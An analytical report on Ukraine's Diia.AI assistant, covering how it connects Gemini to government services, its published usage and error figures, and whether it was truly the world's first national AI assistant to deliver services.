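The assistant's software gives Gemini descriptions like this one together with the user's message. Gemini answers with the name of a service and the inputs, for example "order_income_certificate, January 2025 to December 2025". If the user hasn't mentioned a period, Gemini can ask for one. Gemini only writes the structured request, and other software decides whether to carry it out.

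The illustration has no field for the user's name because Diia identifies the user from their login. If the real service works the same way, a model that made a mistake or was manipulated could not order someone else's certificate by filling in a different name. Digital State UA says that Diia adds personal data locally after the model has replied, which suggests that the real service does work this way.

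Iefremov told Thian that MCP allows the agent to start only "a limited set of pre-approved actions". Kitsoft also built a service layer between the agent and the rest of the system, which prevents the agent from accessing the registers directly or changing a service's rules. Even if a jailbreak got past the guardrail, Gemini could still request only actions on the approved list.

The call then goes to Liquio, the Kitsoft platform that the Diia portal runs on. From here the process is much the same as if the user had found the service in a menu and filled in the form. Diia retrieves the data from the register and generates the document. Fedorov wrote that the certificate appears in the user's portal account and that the user gets an email when it is ready. According to Digital State UA, the user also receives the certificate itself by email.

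By these accounts, Gemini never receives the income figures and has no part in writing the certificate. This is probably the most important safeguard in the design. If the model misunderstands a request, the user may receive the wrong document or none, but the model can't put an invented salary in a certificate. A bank can treat the certificate like any other from Diia because the same conventional software produced it.

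Questions about personal records work a little differently. If a user asks which tax group they belong to, Gemini writes the reply without the personal details, and Diia adds them on its own side.

This protects privacy but limits how helpful the conversation can be. If Gemini doesn't receive a person's income, it can't determine whether they earn too much for a benefit. The user would have to type the figure, or Diia would have to make the comparison with ordinary rules and send Gemini only the result. The ministry will face the same choice with proactive services.

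### Why Kitsoft could connect it quickly

Liquio is a low-code platform, so developers assemble services largely from ready-made parts and write relatively little code. The parts include forms, checks on what people enter, connections to registers and the sequence of steps an application goes through. Kitsoft says a product that would normally take six months to a year takes about a month and a half on Liquio. The usual team is an analyst, one or two low-code developers, a tester and a project manager.

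Liquio made it easier to connect government services to an AI assistant because every service on the platform has the same basic structure. Iefremov told Thian that this makes it clear "what is the input of the service", which an MCP description has to specify. Developers could build a common service layer and connect individual services to it, whereas if each agency had built its service differently, they would have had to study each one and write a separate connection for it. Kitsoft had also spent two years on AI research before the ministry asked for an assistant.

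The design can work outside Diia, at least in principle. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a similar design for LiquioAI, a separate EU-funded assistant. LiquioAI uses MCP tools, removes identifying data before any call to a language model and restores it afterwards. The plan was to test it with public administrations in Belgium, Ukraine or another European country.

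Even with a standard structure, not every service is suitable for a chat. Some Liquio services are fully automatic. For example, no official needs to review an application to register as a sole proprietor through Diia. Others depend on a human decision. A person whose home has been damaged must send photographs and an application to a commission, so even a perfect assistant could only submit the application and report back later.

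Progress since the launch suggests that another part of the work took longer than connecting Gemini to Liquio. In an October 2025 interview, according to a summary published by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, Ovcharenko said that 20 services accounted for 70% of all requests in Diia and that the ministry would start with the ten most popular. By July 2026 the portal assistant still issued only the income certificate, although Digital State UA gives entrepreneur registration as another example of a call through MCP.

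Ovcharenko named integration with registers, growing demand and security among the harder problems. In his talk summary, he described some of the registers as complex legacy systems, meaning old software that is difficult to change. Apolitical adds that the team redesigned services around how people would ask for them in conversation, which a common platform can't do automatically. Kitsoft makes its money by installing and adapting Liquio, so it has an interest in emphasising the part that went quickly.

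### Adding a voice

The portal's voice feature converts the user's speech to text and reads the reply aloud in a synthetic voice. The assistant processes the request in the usual way, so voice gives Gemini no additional powers.

Kitsoft built most of the software around ElevenLabs' speech technology. According to Kitsoft, its work included the portal's chat interface, the controls for microphone access and the ability to switch between speaking and typing in one conversation. Users have to turn voice on in the settings. The partners' first prototype was a talking "digital twin" of Fedorov, according to GovInsider's *Ukrainian residents can now speak to its government portal Diia.AI*.

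Voice complicates the flow of personal data. The gateway can't remove a name from a message until software has turned the speech into text, so the speech recognition system has to process the user's original words. To read out someone's insurance record, the speech system also has to receive details that Diia had kept from Gemini. The ministry did not say in its launch notice whether speech is processed on ElevenLabs' servers or inside Diia's own systems. Its assurances that personal data stays within Diia were about Gemini and were made before the voice launch.

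### The traffic fine

For a traffic fine, the system sends the first message in the app, and the driver presses a button to pay. If the car belongs to someone else, the person who was driving can accept responsibility. The chat also offers a way to appeal, Komersant Ukrainian reports.

The message can use a standard template, and the driver decides whether to pay, appeal or accept responsibility. Gemini might help if the driver asks what the violation means or how an appeal works, but the payment doesn't depend on it.

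The confirmation protects drivers from losing money through an automatic payment for someone else's offence or a mistake in the register. The income certificate needs less protection because it is free and users can ignore one they don't want.

The app's residence certificates work more like the portal's income certificate, since the user asks for them in ordinary language. The ministry said at the launch that issuing one takes minutes, and a few days later said it takes seconds. Public descriptions of Liquio and MCP mostly concern the portal, so it is less certain that the app agent uses exactly the same connection.

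### How far does "agent" fit?

When the portal assistant issues an income certificate, it is an AI agent in the basic sense that Gemini uses other software to complete a task. But Gemini only chooses a service from a short list, may ask for missing information, and writes the reply. The login, the register search, the contents of the certificate and its delivery all follow fixed procedures.

Fedorov described AI agents much more ambitiously, writing that they work by "independently building action plans" and carry out every stage of a task on their own. An income certificate requires no plan, because it takes only one service. A better example would be an assistant that learned of a birth, worked out which registrations and payments applied to that family, completed them in the right order and dealt with a rejected application. Danylo Tsvok's definition of the agentic state would require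 something like this.

For many users, the hard part may be choosing the right service rather than completing the fixed steps that follow. Someone who doesn't know the official name of a document may benefit a lot from a system that recognises it from a vague description. But that benefit comes from Gemini's ability to understand language, and a simple search assistant that opened the right form would provide much of it.

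Gemini's small role is also a strength, because most people would not want a language model to decide their official income or make up a new procedure for issuing certificates. The ministry could safely give Gemini more choice over which services to suggest, since users can turn down a bad suggestion. It would need much better evidence about how often Gemini makes mistakes before letting it submit applications or spend money on its own judgement.

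It is therefore fair to call Diia.AI an "agent" when it issues a certificate, as long as readers don't take the word to imply much independence, but the word doesn't fit the traffic-fine notices.

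## What do the published results show?

Several million people have used Diia.AI, most of them in the app, but the ministry has published much less about what they got from it. The clearest count of delivered services is from March 2026, when the portal assistant had more than 200,000 users and had issued just over 6,000 income certificates.

### How many people have used it?

Officials have released usage figures piecemeal, in interviews, talks and short notices. Fedorov gave the most detailed figures the day after the portal launched, in dev.ua's *Let's make Ukraine an AI-friendly state*, and an update later that month, in dev.ua's *Over 35,000 Ukrainians have already used "Diia.AI"*. razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026) reports the app's first million users, and Koval gave the same number in her op-ed.

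| Date | Version | People | Messages | Certificates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 (first day) | Portal | 4,364 | 19,344 | 425 | Fedorov, in dev.ua |
| Mid-September 2025 (two weeks) | Portal | 20,000 | 64,000 | Not given | Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine |
| Late September 2025 | Portal | Over 35,000 | Not given | Over 1,000 | Fedorov, in dev.ua |
| March 2026 | Portal | Over 200,000 | Not given | Over 6,000 | Danylo Tsvok, in RBC-Ukraine |
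| June 2026 | Portal | Over 350,000 | 2 million | Not given | Ministry update, in EconoTimes |
| May 2026 (first 24 hours) | App | 100,000 | Not given | Not given | Koval, in RBC-Ukraine |
| May 2026 (one week) | App | 1 million | Not given | Not given | razomua.media |
| About two weeks after launch | App | Nearly 2 million | Not given | Not given | Koval, in RBC-Ukraine |
| June 2026 (one month) | App | 3 million | Not given | Not given | Ministry, in EconoTimes |
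| November 2026 | Unclear | 3.7 million | Not given | Not given | Ferchuk |

All of these figures come from the ministry or its officials. The three million figure is the least certain, because EconoTimes reported it second-hand in November, five months after the period it covers. But it fits the trend, since Koval had already reported nearly two million.

One million people is about 4% of the app's 24 million users, and three million is about 12%. The portal assistant had reached about 5% of the portal's users after nine months.

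The app agent attracted about 23 times as many people on its first day as the portal assistant had, although the app has only three or four times as many users as the portal. The ministry put a Diia.AI button inside an app that many Ukrainians already use for their documents, so trying it took almost no effort.

Ferchuk's figure is the newest and the hardest to interpret. She wrote in her November column that Diia.AI had helped 3.7 million people in three months. She was listing the results of her first 100 days, so she may have meant everyone who used the assistant in that period. If so, interest has held up well since the launch.

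But 3.7 million could be a running total. The app agent would then have gained at most 700,000 people between mid-June and November, or roughly 5,000 a day, compared with about 100,000 a day in its first month. If the total also includes the portal's 350,000 users, the app's gain was about half that. Some decline would be normal once the novelty wore off, but a government deciding whether to build its own assistant would want to know how many people came back. The ministry could answer this by publishing Diia.AI's monthly user numbers.

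None of these announcements defines a "user". The counts might include someone who typed "hello" and left, or someone who opened the chat only to read a notice about a traffic fine. The wording also varies. Koval told RBC-Ukraine that nearly two million people had used the app agent, but the summary at the top of the interview says it had "helped" two million.

Portal users sent an average of about four messages each on the first day and nearly six each by June. People may have returned with new questions, or they may have needed more attempts to get an answer. Two million messages in nine months is about 220,000 a month, which is in line with what the developers expected. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation reported in October 2025 that Ovcharenko had planned for 150,000 requests a month and then saw that the number would reach 300,000.

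### How many received a service?

If 6,000 certificates went to 200,000 users, at most about 3% of users received one. The true share was probably lower, because some people may have ordered more than one certificate and the number of users was out of date. The Ministry of Digital Transformation had already published that number on 5 February in *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026). If it then grew steadily towards the 350,000 reported in June, the assistant had around 250,000 users by mid-March, and about 2.4% of them had received a certificate.

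Many of the other 97% probably came for advice, out of curiosity or to try to break the assistant, so it didn't necessarily fail them. A better measure would be the share of people asking for a certificate who received one. The ministry should be able to calculate this from its logs, because it already counts conversations and certificates.

The launch-day results were much stronger. The assistant had 4,364 users and issued 425 certificates, about one for every ten users. Fedorov said this was 23% of all income certificates people ordered that day. In March 2026, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine was still citing that share, rounded up to a quarter.

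That share almost certainly didn't last. If 425 was 23% of the total, people ordered about 1,850 certificates that day, some 1,400 of them without the chat. Between then and March, the assistant issued only about 30 a day. If orders by other routes stayed at 1,400 a day, the chat's share fell to about 2%. This estimate is rough because demand on 1 September may have been unusual. But launch-day publicity had told people exactly what to type, and some of the 425 may have ordered a certificate mainly to test the chat.

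dev.ua reported Bornyakov as saying in mid-May that the portal assistant had issued more than 350,000 certificates and received over six million requests. To reach that total from 6,000 certificates in March, it would have had to issue around 5,000 a day, nearly three times as many as people ordered through all channels combined on launch day. Three weeks later, Koval gave the same figure for the number of portal users. Bornyakov or the reporter probably mistook the number of users for the number of certificates.

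The six million figure is harder to explain, since the ministry reported two million messages in its June update. Bornyakov said a very large part of the requests were attacks, so he may have included messages the filter blocked. The ministry may also count several requests within one message.

Counts of delivered services are harder to find for the app. In June, Koval gave only user numbers, and Ferchuk's main figure in November was also a number of users. This gap is significant because the app agent has about ten times as many users as the portal assistant and is the version the ministry most wants other countries to notice. The ministry does count how often people use Diia as a whole, and Ferchuk reported more than 32 million uses of its services in 100 days.

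A total for the app should also separate residence certificates from traffic fines, since a driver can pay a fine from an automatic notice without typing anything. If fines made up most of the total, it would be weak evidence of how well the AI understands requests.

### Satisfaction and savings

Apolitical reports in a case study that user satisfaction was above 80% during the initial rollout. This appears to be a measurement, but the case study doesn't give the number of respondents, the question they were asked or the exact dates. AI helped write the case study, according to a note at the end, and most of its account follows the ministry's.

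The "above 80%" score may come from the like and dislike buttons in the chat. In its July notice, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation asked people to use these buttons but gave no results. If so, the score would be the share of ratings that were likes, and it would leave out people who gave up without pressing either button.

Even a carefully measured score would not show whether the answers were right. Users who receive a certificate within seconds can reasonably judge that the service worked, but if they ask which grants they qualify for, they may be pleased with a clear, friendly answer and discover only weeks later that it was wrong.

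The savings are forecasts. Apolitical reports that Diia.AI is projected to save citizens more than one million hours a year and cut enquiries that need a member of staff by 30%. It says that wider use will have to confirm the early figures.

The first forecast depends heavily on the app. At the rate up to March, the portal assistant would issue about 12,000 certificates a year. To save a million hours, each certificate would have to save about 83 hours, which is impossible for a document that people could already order online. But if 3.7 million people used Diia.AI in a year, each would need to save only about 16 minutes. That is more plausible, although people who opened the chat only out of curiosity would have saved no time.

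The estimated time saving also depends on what Diia.AI is compared with. Getting an income certificate through the chat might save hours compared with travelling to an office and queuing, but most of that saving comes from Diia, which offered the certificate online before the assistant existed. Diia.AI saves only the time someone would have spent finding the service and filling in the form. That might be a few minutes for a confident user, and much more for someone who would otherwise have given up or asked a relative for help. Timing both kinds of user with the online form and with the chat would give a far better estimate.

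The staffing forecast has a similar problem, because Apolitical doesn't say how many enquiries staff handle now. A separate AI system already answers about nine in ten questions to Diia's customer support. If the forecast covers only the remaining tenth, a 30% reduction would mean staff handle about three fewer enquiries in every 100.

### The support consultant

The support consultant is a separate system from Diia.AI, but their results are easy to confuse. RBC-Ukraine's March article, for example, described the portal assistant and then immediately reported that AI handled more than 90% of support enquiries. The consultant opened in June 2025, before Diia.AI, and answers people who write to customer support through Telegram, Viber or Facebook Messenger. It was built on ChatGPT, according to Babel's *More than half of the requests in "Diia" are already processed*, whereas Diia.AI uses Gemini.

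The consultant improved quickly. Early on, when it covered about 45 services, it closed more than half of all requests; the ministry's original target was 50%. The share had reached 85% after more than 500,000 conversations, according to dev.ua's *AI consultant "Diia" independently conducted over 500,000 dialogues with citizens*. By the time it had handled a million requests, it covered more than 165 services, replied in about five seconds and handled about 90% of requests without an operator, according to razomua.media's *Diia's AI processed over 1 million requests*.

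Much of the improvement probably came from covering more subjects. The original 45 services accounted for about 65% of support requests. The consultant was closing more than half of all requests, so it was already handling at least three-quarters of those it was meant to answer. To close 90% of all requests, the ministry had to add the remaining subjects.

The ministry says the consultant "resolves" these enquiries, but the figure seems to measure how many end without an operator. In difficult cases, the consultant asks the person to fill in a form or passes the question to staff. Someone who gives up after a poor answer doesn't reach an operator, so their enquiry might count as resolved. To check whether enquiries were resolved, the ministry could ask people a day later if they had solved their problem, or count how many wrote again about the same thing.

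People and requests also seem to have been confused here. In February the Ministry of Digital Transformation wrote that the consultant had helped more than one million Ukrainians. In May razomua.media reported over a million requests from almost 900,000 people. The difference is small, but the number of people helped should not be lower in May than in February.

The consultant is probably better evidence than Diia.AI that AI has reduced officials' workload. It handles questions that people would otherwise have sent to staff, and some former operators now train the system and check its replies. Diia.AI's effect on workload is harder to judge because many of its users might never have contacted anyone otherwise.

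### What is known about errors?

In May 2026, razomua.media noted that the ministry publishes figures on reach and speed but not on the error rate. The outlet also asked who checks the agent's accuracy and how users can contest a mistake.

Since Gemini doesn't write the certificates, its likeliest errors are choosing the wrong service, failing to complete a request and giving incorrect advice.

Incorrect advice is the most worrying of these because users may never notice it. Someone who receives the wrong certificate will probably see the mistake and try again, but someone wrongly told that they don't qualify for a grant may just not apply. They would have no reason to press "dislike" or complain, so the error wouldn't show up in user feedback. Someone who knows the rules has to read the conversation to find it.

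The hostile messages make any error rate harder to interpret. The assistant is right to refuse when someone tries to trick it, but an automatic count might record the refusal as an unanswered request. If a large part of the portal's traffic really was hostile, the ministry would have to separate out those messages before calculating how often ordinary people received a good answer.

New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in 2023, gave business owners the kind of wrong advice that users may not notice. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. Eric Adams, then the mayor, kept the chatbot online. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to shut it down.

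The reporters found the problem by asking questions whose legal answers they could check. A count of users would not have revealed it. Journalists or lawyers with a Diia login could test Diia.AI the same way, for instance by asking about benefits for a range of invented families and comparing the replies with the law.

### A fuller evaluation: GOV.UK Chat

The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) published more detailed results before it launched its own assistant, GOV.UK Chat. The assistant answers questions using the official guidance on GOV.UK, the British government's website. It officially opened in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026, the same day as Diia's app agent, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

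*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots that the Government Digital Service ran over 18 months. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in a test version of the app over four weeks.

| What GDS wanted to know | How it found out | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Are the answers accurate? | Subject experts and automated tools assessed them | 90%, up from 76% in the earliest benchmark |
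| Does it answer questions within its scope? | Staff reviewed answers from the pilots | 88% |
| How long does an answer take? | Measured response times | 10.7 seconds on average |
| Do people find it useful? | Survey of app users | 73% found it useful; 64% were satisfied |
| Can people trick it? | Counted attempts in both pilots | 508 attempts, none successful |

For the web pilot, staff reviewed and scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand. GDS also watched people use the assistant in 99 remote tests, each with five timed tasks, and had 15 other people keep diaries for a week. These methods can reveal problems that a satisfaction score misses, such as when a user reads a correct answer but still doesn't know what to do next.

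Assessors rated an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the 10% of answers that failed covered only part of the question, so some of them were still useful.

GOV.UK Chat gave no answer to about 12 of every 100 questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to the questions it answered, about 79 received an accurate answer and nine received one that fell short. For someone asking about a visa or a benefit, no answer may be better than a wrong one, because they will know to look elsewhere.

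The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains how the team used such results to improve the system. The team assessed whether answers stuck to the guidance, addressed the question, were accurate and included all the necessary details, and whether the system performed consistently and avoided inappropriate replies. Each change had to improve at least one of these without making the others worse.

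Assessing the correctness and completeness of answers separately would be useful for Diia.AI too. If someone asks how to claim compensation for a damaged house, an answer could correctly explain how to take the photographs but omit the application to the commission. A person who followed that answer exactly could receive no compensation.

GDS runs automated tests that compare new versions' answers with prepared ones, partly by using another language model as a judge. Experts read real conversations, and security specialists try to make the system misbehave. After release, software monitors live conversations and sends possible problems to people for review. This testing led to changes. For example, some people in the web pilot received no answer because their question was ambiguous, so GDS enabled the assistant to ask what they meant.

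GDS evaluated its own product, with help on the safety tests from the AI Security Institute, which is also part of the government. GDS doesn't break the 90% down by topic in its summary, so a reader can't tell whether the assistant is equally reliable on driving licences and on immigration. It also doesn't separate minor omissions from mistakes that could cost someone money. GDS says GOV.UK Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on government questions, but it gives no scores for them.

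The satisfaction figures are particularly weak evidence. The 64% for GOV.UK Chat seems to come from only 45 survey responses, so it would represent about 29 people. The true share could easily be anywhere from 50% to 78%, even if those 45 were typical of all users, and people who joined a trial on an iPhone may not have been. The figures therefore don't show that Ukrainians like Diia.AI, at 80%, more than British users like GOV.UK Chat.

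The pilots were also small compared with the use of Diia.AI. GOV.UK Chat had about 7,800 users and 15,000 questions between its early release on 26 March and its official launch, while the Diia app agent had 100,000 users in one day. GDS chose not to publicise the early release so that it could watch how the assistant worked in ordinary use. It says the assistant performed the same as in the recent pilot, but gives no new accuracy figure.

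GOV.UK Chat is also simpler than Diia.AI. It has no access to people's records and can't issue a certificate, so GDS had no delivered services to count. The British method would work for Diia.AI's advice, since reviewers could compare a sample of replies with Ukrainian rules. But Diia.AI also issues certificates, so the ministry would have to report how many people asked for one, how many received the right one and how many gave up.

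The ministry could estimate Diia.AI's error rate without a huge research programme. GDS scored 1,084 answers by hand in its first pilot. A sample of that size would let the ministry estimate the rate to within about three percentage points, provided that it chose the conversations at random and the reviewers knew the rules. Users had 6,366 conversations with the Diia portal assistant on its first day, and the ministry has former support operators who already check an AI system's replies.

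## Was Diia.AI the first national AI assistant to deliver government services?

Diia.AI was probably not the first, if "AI assistant" has its ordinary meaning. In April 2025, five months before Diia.AI opened, an official in Kazakhstan said that a telephone robot at the state contact centre was already providing certificates. Diia.AI was probably the first national assistant to use a language model to issue an official document in a text chat, but that depends on what Albania's assistant was doing earlier in 2025, which Albania's government has not clearly explained.

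### The wording of the claim

The ministry and its partners have made the claim in several versions that don't all mean the same thing. Versions appear in the launch notice, in Fedorov's remarks to the president, and in Digital State UA's *Ukraine Breaks New Ground*, which announced a world record. Another is in *Diia.AI* (2025), an article about Kitsoft's work on the assistant from Lviv IT Cluster, an association of technology companies.

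| Wording | Where it appeared | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| "world's first national AI assistant that delivers real public services" | Digital State UA, September 2025 | The fullest early version, but it doesn't specify a chat |
| "world's first national AI assistant for public services" | The same notice | Drops delivery |
| "world's first AI assistant to deliver government services directly in a chat interface" | Fedorov, quoted by the President of Ukraine, September 2025 | Adds the chat, drops "national" |
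| "world's first national AI assistant, which provides government services at scale" | Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, October 2025 | Adds "at scale" |
| First to provide government services "at the national level" | Digital State UA, November 2025 | Much the same as the launch version |
| "world's first government service powered by an AI assistant" | Lviv IT Cluster, December 2025 | Drops "national" |
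| "world's first national AI agent" | Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, May 2026 | Replaces "assistant" with "agent" |

The words "delivers services" matter most to the ministry. In its launch notice, it acknowledged that Estonia, Singapore, the UK, France and Japan already had AI assistants, but said Ukraine's was the first on a national scale to provide finished services as well as advice. That is a fair distinction from GOV.UK Chat, for example. But the ministry also used looser wording in the same notice, calling Diia.AI the first national AI assistant for public services. That contradicts its acknowledgement, unless none of the five countries' assistants was national.

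The ministry's list also leaves out Albania, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, the countries whose assistants came closest to delivering services before September 2025.

"National" excludes assistants offered only by a city, a region or an emirate. It describes who can use an assistant, so a national assistant can still have few users. The ministry sometimes conflates availability with use. In October 2025 it wrote that Diia.AI provided services "at scale". The assistant was then open to the whole country, but it could issue only the income certificate and had issued little more than a thousand by the latest count.

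Software that recognises speech and works out what a caller wants is a form of AI, and some governments have used it on their telephone lines for years. The word "AI" doesn't exclude such software, because none of the wordings of the claim specifies generative AI, the kind that writes new text, as Gemini does.

Changing "assistant" to "agent" doesn't help much either, because any earlier assistant that delivered a service would qualify as an agent too.

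The launch notice claims a national first but doesn't limit it to text chat, so an earlier national telephone robot could disprove it. Fedorov specified a chat but left out "national", so an earlier assistant in a single emirate could disprove his version. An OECD database includes both conditions in its claim, which makes it harder to disprove.

### What did outside bodies recognise?

The most direct outside support for the claim is a world record. On 4 November 2025, at the WINWIN Summit in Kyiv, an organisation called the World Records Book recognised Diia.AI in two categories, "First" and "Invention". According to UNN's *World Record*, the organisation's chief executive, Hanna Krysiuk, gave certificates to Fedorov, the head of the East Europe Foundation, a Swiss government delegate and a British diplomat. All four recipients represented organisations with a stake in Diia.AI. Britain and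 Switzerland had supported its development, and the foundation ran the Swiss-Ukrainian programme.

That is normal at an award ceremony, but neither UNN nor the ministry explained how the record body had looked for earlier assistants or why it had rejected the ones it found. Without that explanation, the certificate adds little to the ministry's own statement.

Krysiuk is also general director of the Book of Records of Ukraine, a private project that began in 2002 and registers some records for free and others for a fee. The same people probably run both. The Ukrainian book grew from about 1,500 records in 2012 to 20,000 in 2018, or around eight a day. Its staff may check some carefully, but at that rate they are unlikely to investigate many in depth.

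Some records are much easier to check than others. The first record in Ukraine's Book of Records was a ten-metre tuxedo, which can be checked by measuring it. Online.UA's *For the first time in the world* reports that the book also recognised five feats of Ukrainian military intelligence, including the first sinking of warships by naval drones. A navy would have struggled to keep an earlier sinking of this kind secret. But a telephone robot in Kazakhstan could issue certificates for months without anyone in Kyiv hearing about it. To confirm a "first" in government services, someone has to search other governments' announcements in their own languages and, ideally, try the systems.

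The better-known Guinness World Records is a separate organisation. Its *How are records measured?* explains that applicants receive official guidelines before an attempt, then either upload evidence for its staff to review or pay for an adjudicator to attend. A process like this could establish that Diia.AI issues certificates, but a separate search would be needed to establish that nobody had done so before.

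Press coverage made the record sound more impressive. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Sets World Record on the Way to Becoming the AI Nation* described Diia.AI as "not a pilot program or limited trial" but a working system that served 23 million people. The ministry was still calling the assistant an open beta. The 23 million must have been the number of Diia users, since about 120,000 people had used Diia.AI by the time it won a European award the same year.

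The European Commission gave that award at SEMIC, its conference on how public administrations share data. The ministry gives the category as "Technologies for People" in Digital State UA's *Diia.AI Named Europe's Top GovTech Solution for Citizens*, while RazomUA's *Ukrainian AI Diia.AI Wins Best Cases Awards 2025 in Public Services Category* calls it solutions for citizens. The ministry says Diia.AI won for its practical impact, focus on citizens and fast launch in wartime. In the same notice, the ministry repeated its claim to a world first but did not say whether the Commission had examined it.

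The SEMIC award supports Koval's wider argument better than the world record does. A government looking for a model to copy should care more about whether an assistant is useful than about whether it came first, and the European institution that gave the award judged Diia.AI useful.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists Diia.AI in an online collection of AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. OECD's *Diia AI Assistant* (2025) calls it the first national AI agent that both answers questions and delivers services "directly in chat". This wording is safer because it includes both conditions. But according to the OECD's label, a national contact point added the entry on 17 October 2025. An OECD analyst updated it in December, so someone at the organisation had at least looked at the text. The entry mentions no comparison with other countries, and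 readers shouldn't treat the claim as the OECD's own finding.

### Albania's Diella

Diella is the assistant on e-Albania, Albania's national portal for government services. It became famous in September 2025, when Prime Minister Edi Rama named it a minister, but its earlier work on the portal could disprove Ukraine's claim that Diia.AI was first.

Albania was planning an assistant to deliver government services well before Ukraine launched one. When the Albanian Government introduced Virtual Assistant 1.0, a text-only guide to e-Albania, it said that version 2.0 would follow in 2024 and complete whole applications for certain documents and services. Rama said at the presentation that users still carried out the process themselves with the assistant's help, but that in future the assistant would do it for them and they would receive the document.

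Version 2.0, Diella, launched slightly late, on 19 January 2025. A2 CNN's *"Diella", Rama presents the new virtual assistant with voice and image* (2025) reported that it used OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's Azure cloud, so it was generative AI like Diia.AI. People could describe what they wanted aloud without knowing a service's official name, and Diella replied with speech and images. Rama also wrote that it would perform services on request. The English version of his post is garbled, but he seems to have meant that Diella would do this in several months, so at launch it probably only gave advice.

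It is hard to tell whether Albania kept the promise before September. According to the Albanian Government (2025), Diella had registered 972,000 interactions by that month, and 36,000 recently issued documents from the platform carried its digital seal. If Diella issued those documents in response to chat requests, Ukraine was not first, and Albania had delivered about six times as many documents by September 2025 as Diia.AI's portal assistant had by the following March.

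But a digital seal doesn't show how someone requested the document. It works like an official stamp, and software could add it to a certificate requested through an ordinary form. The government wrote that the documents came "from the platform" and presented the seal as the innovation, but it didn't say that Diella had taken the requests. This wording fits e-Albania adding a seal to the documents it normally issues at least as well as it fits an assistant delivering services.

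Independent reporting makes it look less likely that Diella delivered services, but doesn't rule it out. *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister*, published by the German broadcaster DW in October 2025, reported that Diella was still a smiling avatar on e-Albania that greeted users with simple answers. Besmir Semanaj, who has worked in information technology for 17 years, told DW that it was "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". He also complained that outsiders didn't know what data it relied on or who was responsible for maintaining it.

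Both were mainly discussing whether Diella could act as a minister. A system can be far from autonomous and still deliver a certificate, as Diia.AI does, so Semanaj's remark doesn't show whether an Albanian could ask Diella for a document and receive it. Still, if users were getting thousands of documents from the chat, a reporter describing what Diella did on the portal would probably have mentioned it.

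Diella probably advised people and may have helped with some orders, but the evidence for and against this is poor. A screen recording from the summer of 2025 of someone asking Diella for a certificate would be stronger evidence than the interaction count, as would a statement from the Albanian government on how many of the 36,000 documents began as a request in the chat.

### Abu Dhabi's TAMM

TAMM is the government services platform of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates. Its AI assistant launched in October 2024 at GITEX Global, a technology exhibition in Dubai, almost a year before Diia.AI.

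There is fairly good evidence that Abu Dhabi's assistant could complete at least one service from the start. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's announcement listed vehicle licence renewal as an "end-to-end conversational experience" with personalised insurance options. If this worked as described, it was arguably a harder task than issuing an income certificate, because the driver also had to choose insurance.

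The announcement also covered ID cards, passports, utility bills and pest control, but mostly as services on the wider platform. The assistant shared an app with TAMM's 800 or more services, but that does not mean it could complete all of them.

Apolitical's case study dates the change later. According to it, the assistant answered questions and made recommendations in October 2024, and the government first described it as able to complete many services for users at the following year's exhibition. Diia.AI opened between those two dates. If the later date were right for every service, Ukraine would have been first by about six weeks.

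Both accounts could be true, since TAMM's assistant may have started with vehicle licences, as the original announcement suggests, and expanded to "many" services by October 2025. TAMM's entry in a UN-backed digital government prize supports the earlier date. The entry, *TAMM AI Assistant*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), describes an assistant that already enabled "secure transactions" and handled 95% of requests without staff. TAMM won the prize in July 2025, so the entry must have been written before Diia.AI existed.

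However, the entry reads as if TAMM's own team wrote it, and its figures suggest that most people were asking questions. It reports more than 400,000 users and a million messages in 630,000 conversations, or about 1.6 messages per conversation. Renewing a licence would probably take more messages than that, unless the user did most of it with buttons. The 95% is the share of requests that staff didn't have to handle, and most of those could also have been questions.

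In October 2025, Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement added a feature called AutoGov to its TAMM platform. Once users set their preferences, AutoGov can renew licences, pay utility bills and book routine medical appointments without a new request each time. The department (2025) called it part of the "world's first transactional AI public servant". Ukraine had made a similar claim six weeks earlier, when it announced Diia.AI as the first assistant to deliver services.

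AutoGov is more ambitious than anything in Diia.AI, but it came too late to affect who was first. Abu Dhabi's largest figure also came too late. In January 2026 the department reported that TAMM had completed more than 1.9 million service cases through conversational AI, according to Apolitical. Some of those cases may date from before September 2025, but the total isn't broken down by month. It is also unclear what counts as a "case". If an answered question does, the figure isn't comparable with Diia.AI's 6,000 certificates.

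Ukraine can fairly exclude TAMM from a list of national assistants because it serves the people of one emirate, although it handles some federal documents, including passports and national ID cards. That distinction matters less to a government choosing a model to copy. According to ITU's entry, TAMM offers more than 940 services from over 40 public and private organisations, and a national government faces much the same problem in bringing services together. By that measure, Abu Dhabi was attempting more in 2024 than Ukraine was in 2025.

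### Kazakhstan's telephone robot

The strongest evidence against the claim, as the ministry usually words it, comes from Kazakhstan. People anywhere in the country can call 1414 to reach a single contact centre for government services. The contact centre belongs to Government for Citizens, the state corporation that also runs the public service centres where Kazakhs apply for documents in person.

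At a government meeting on 1 April 2025, the corporation's head, Arman Kenzhegaliyev, described a voice bot that advised on 60 services and provided ten. El.kz's *Kazakhstan introduces AI to state services* (2025) lists birth certificates, criminal-record certificates and certificates from psychiatric and drug-treatment clinics among the ten. It also reports that the bot handled 20% of the contact centre's traffic in 2024 and that the plan was to double that share in 2025.

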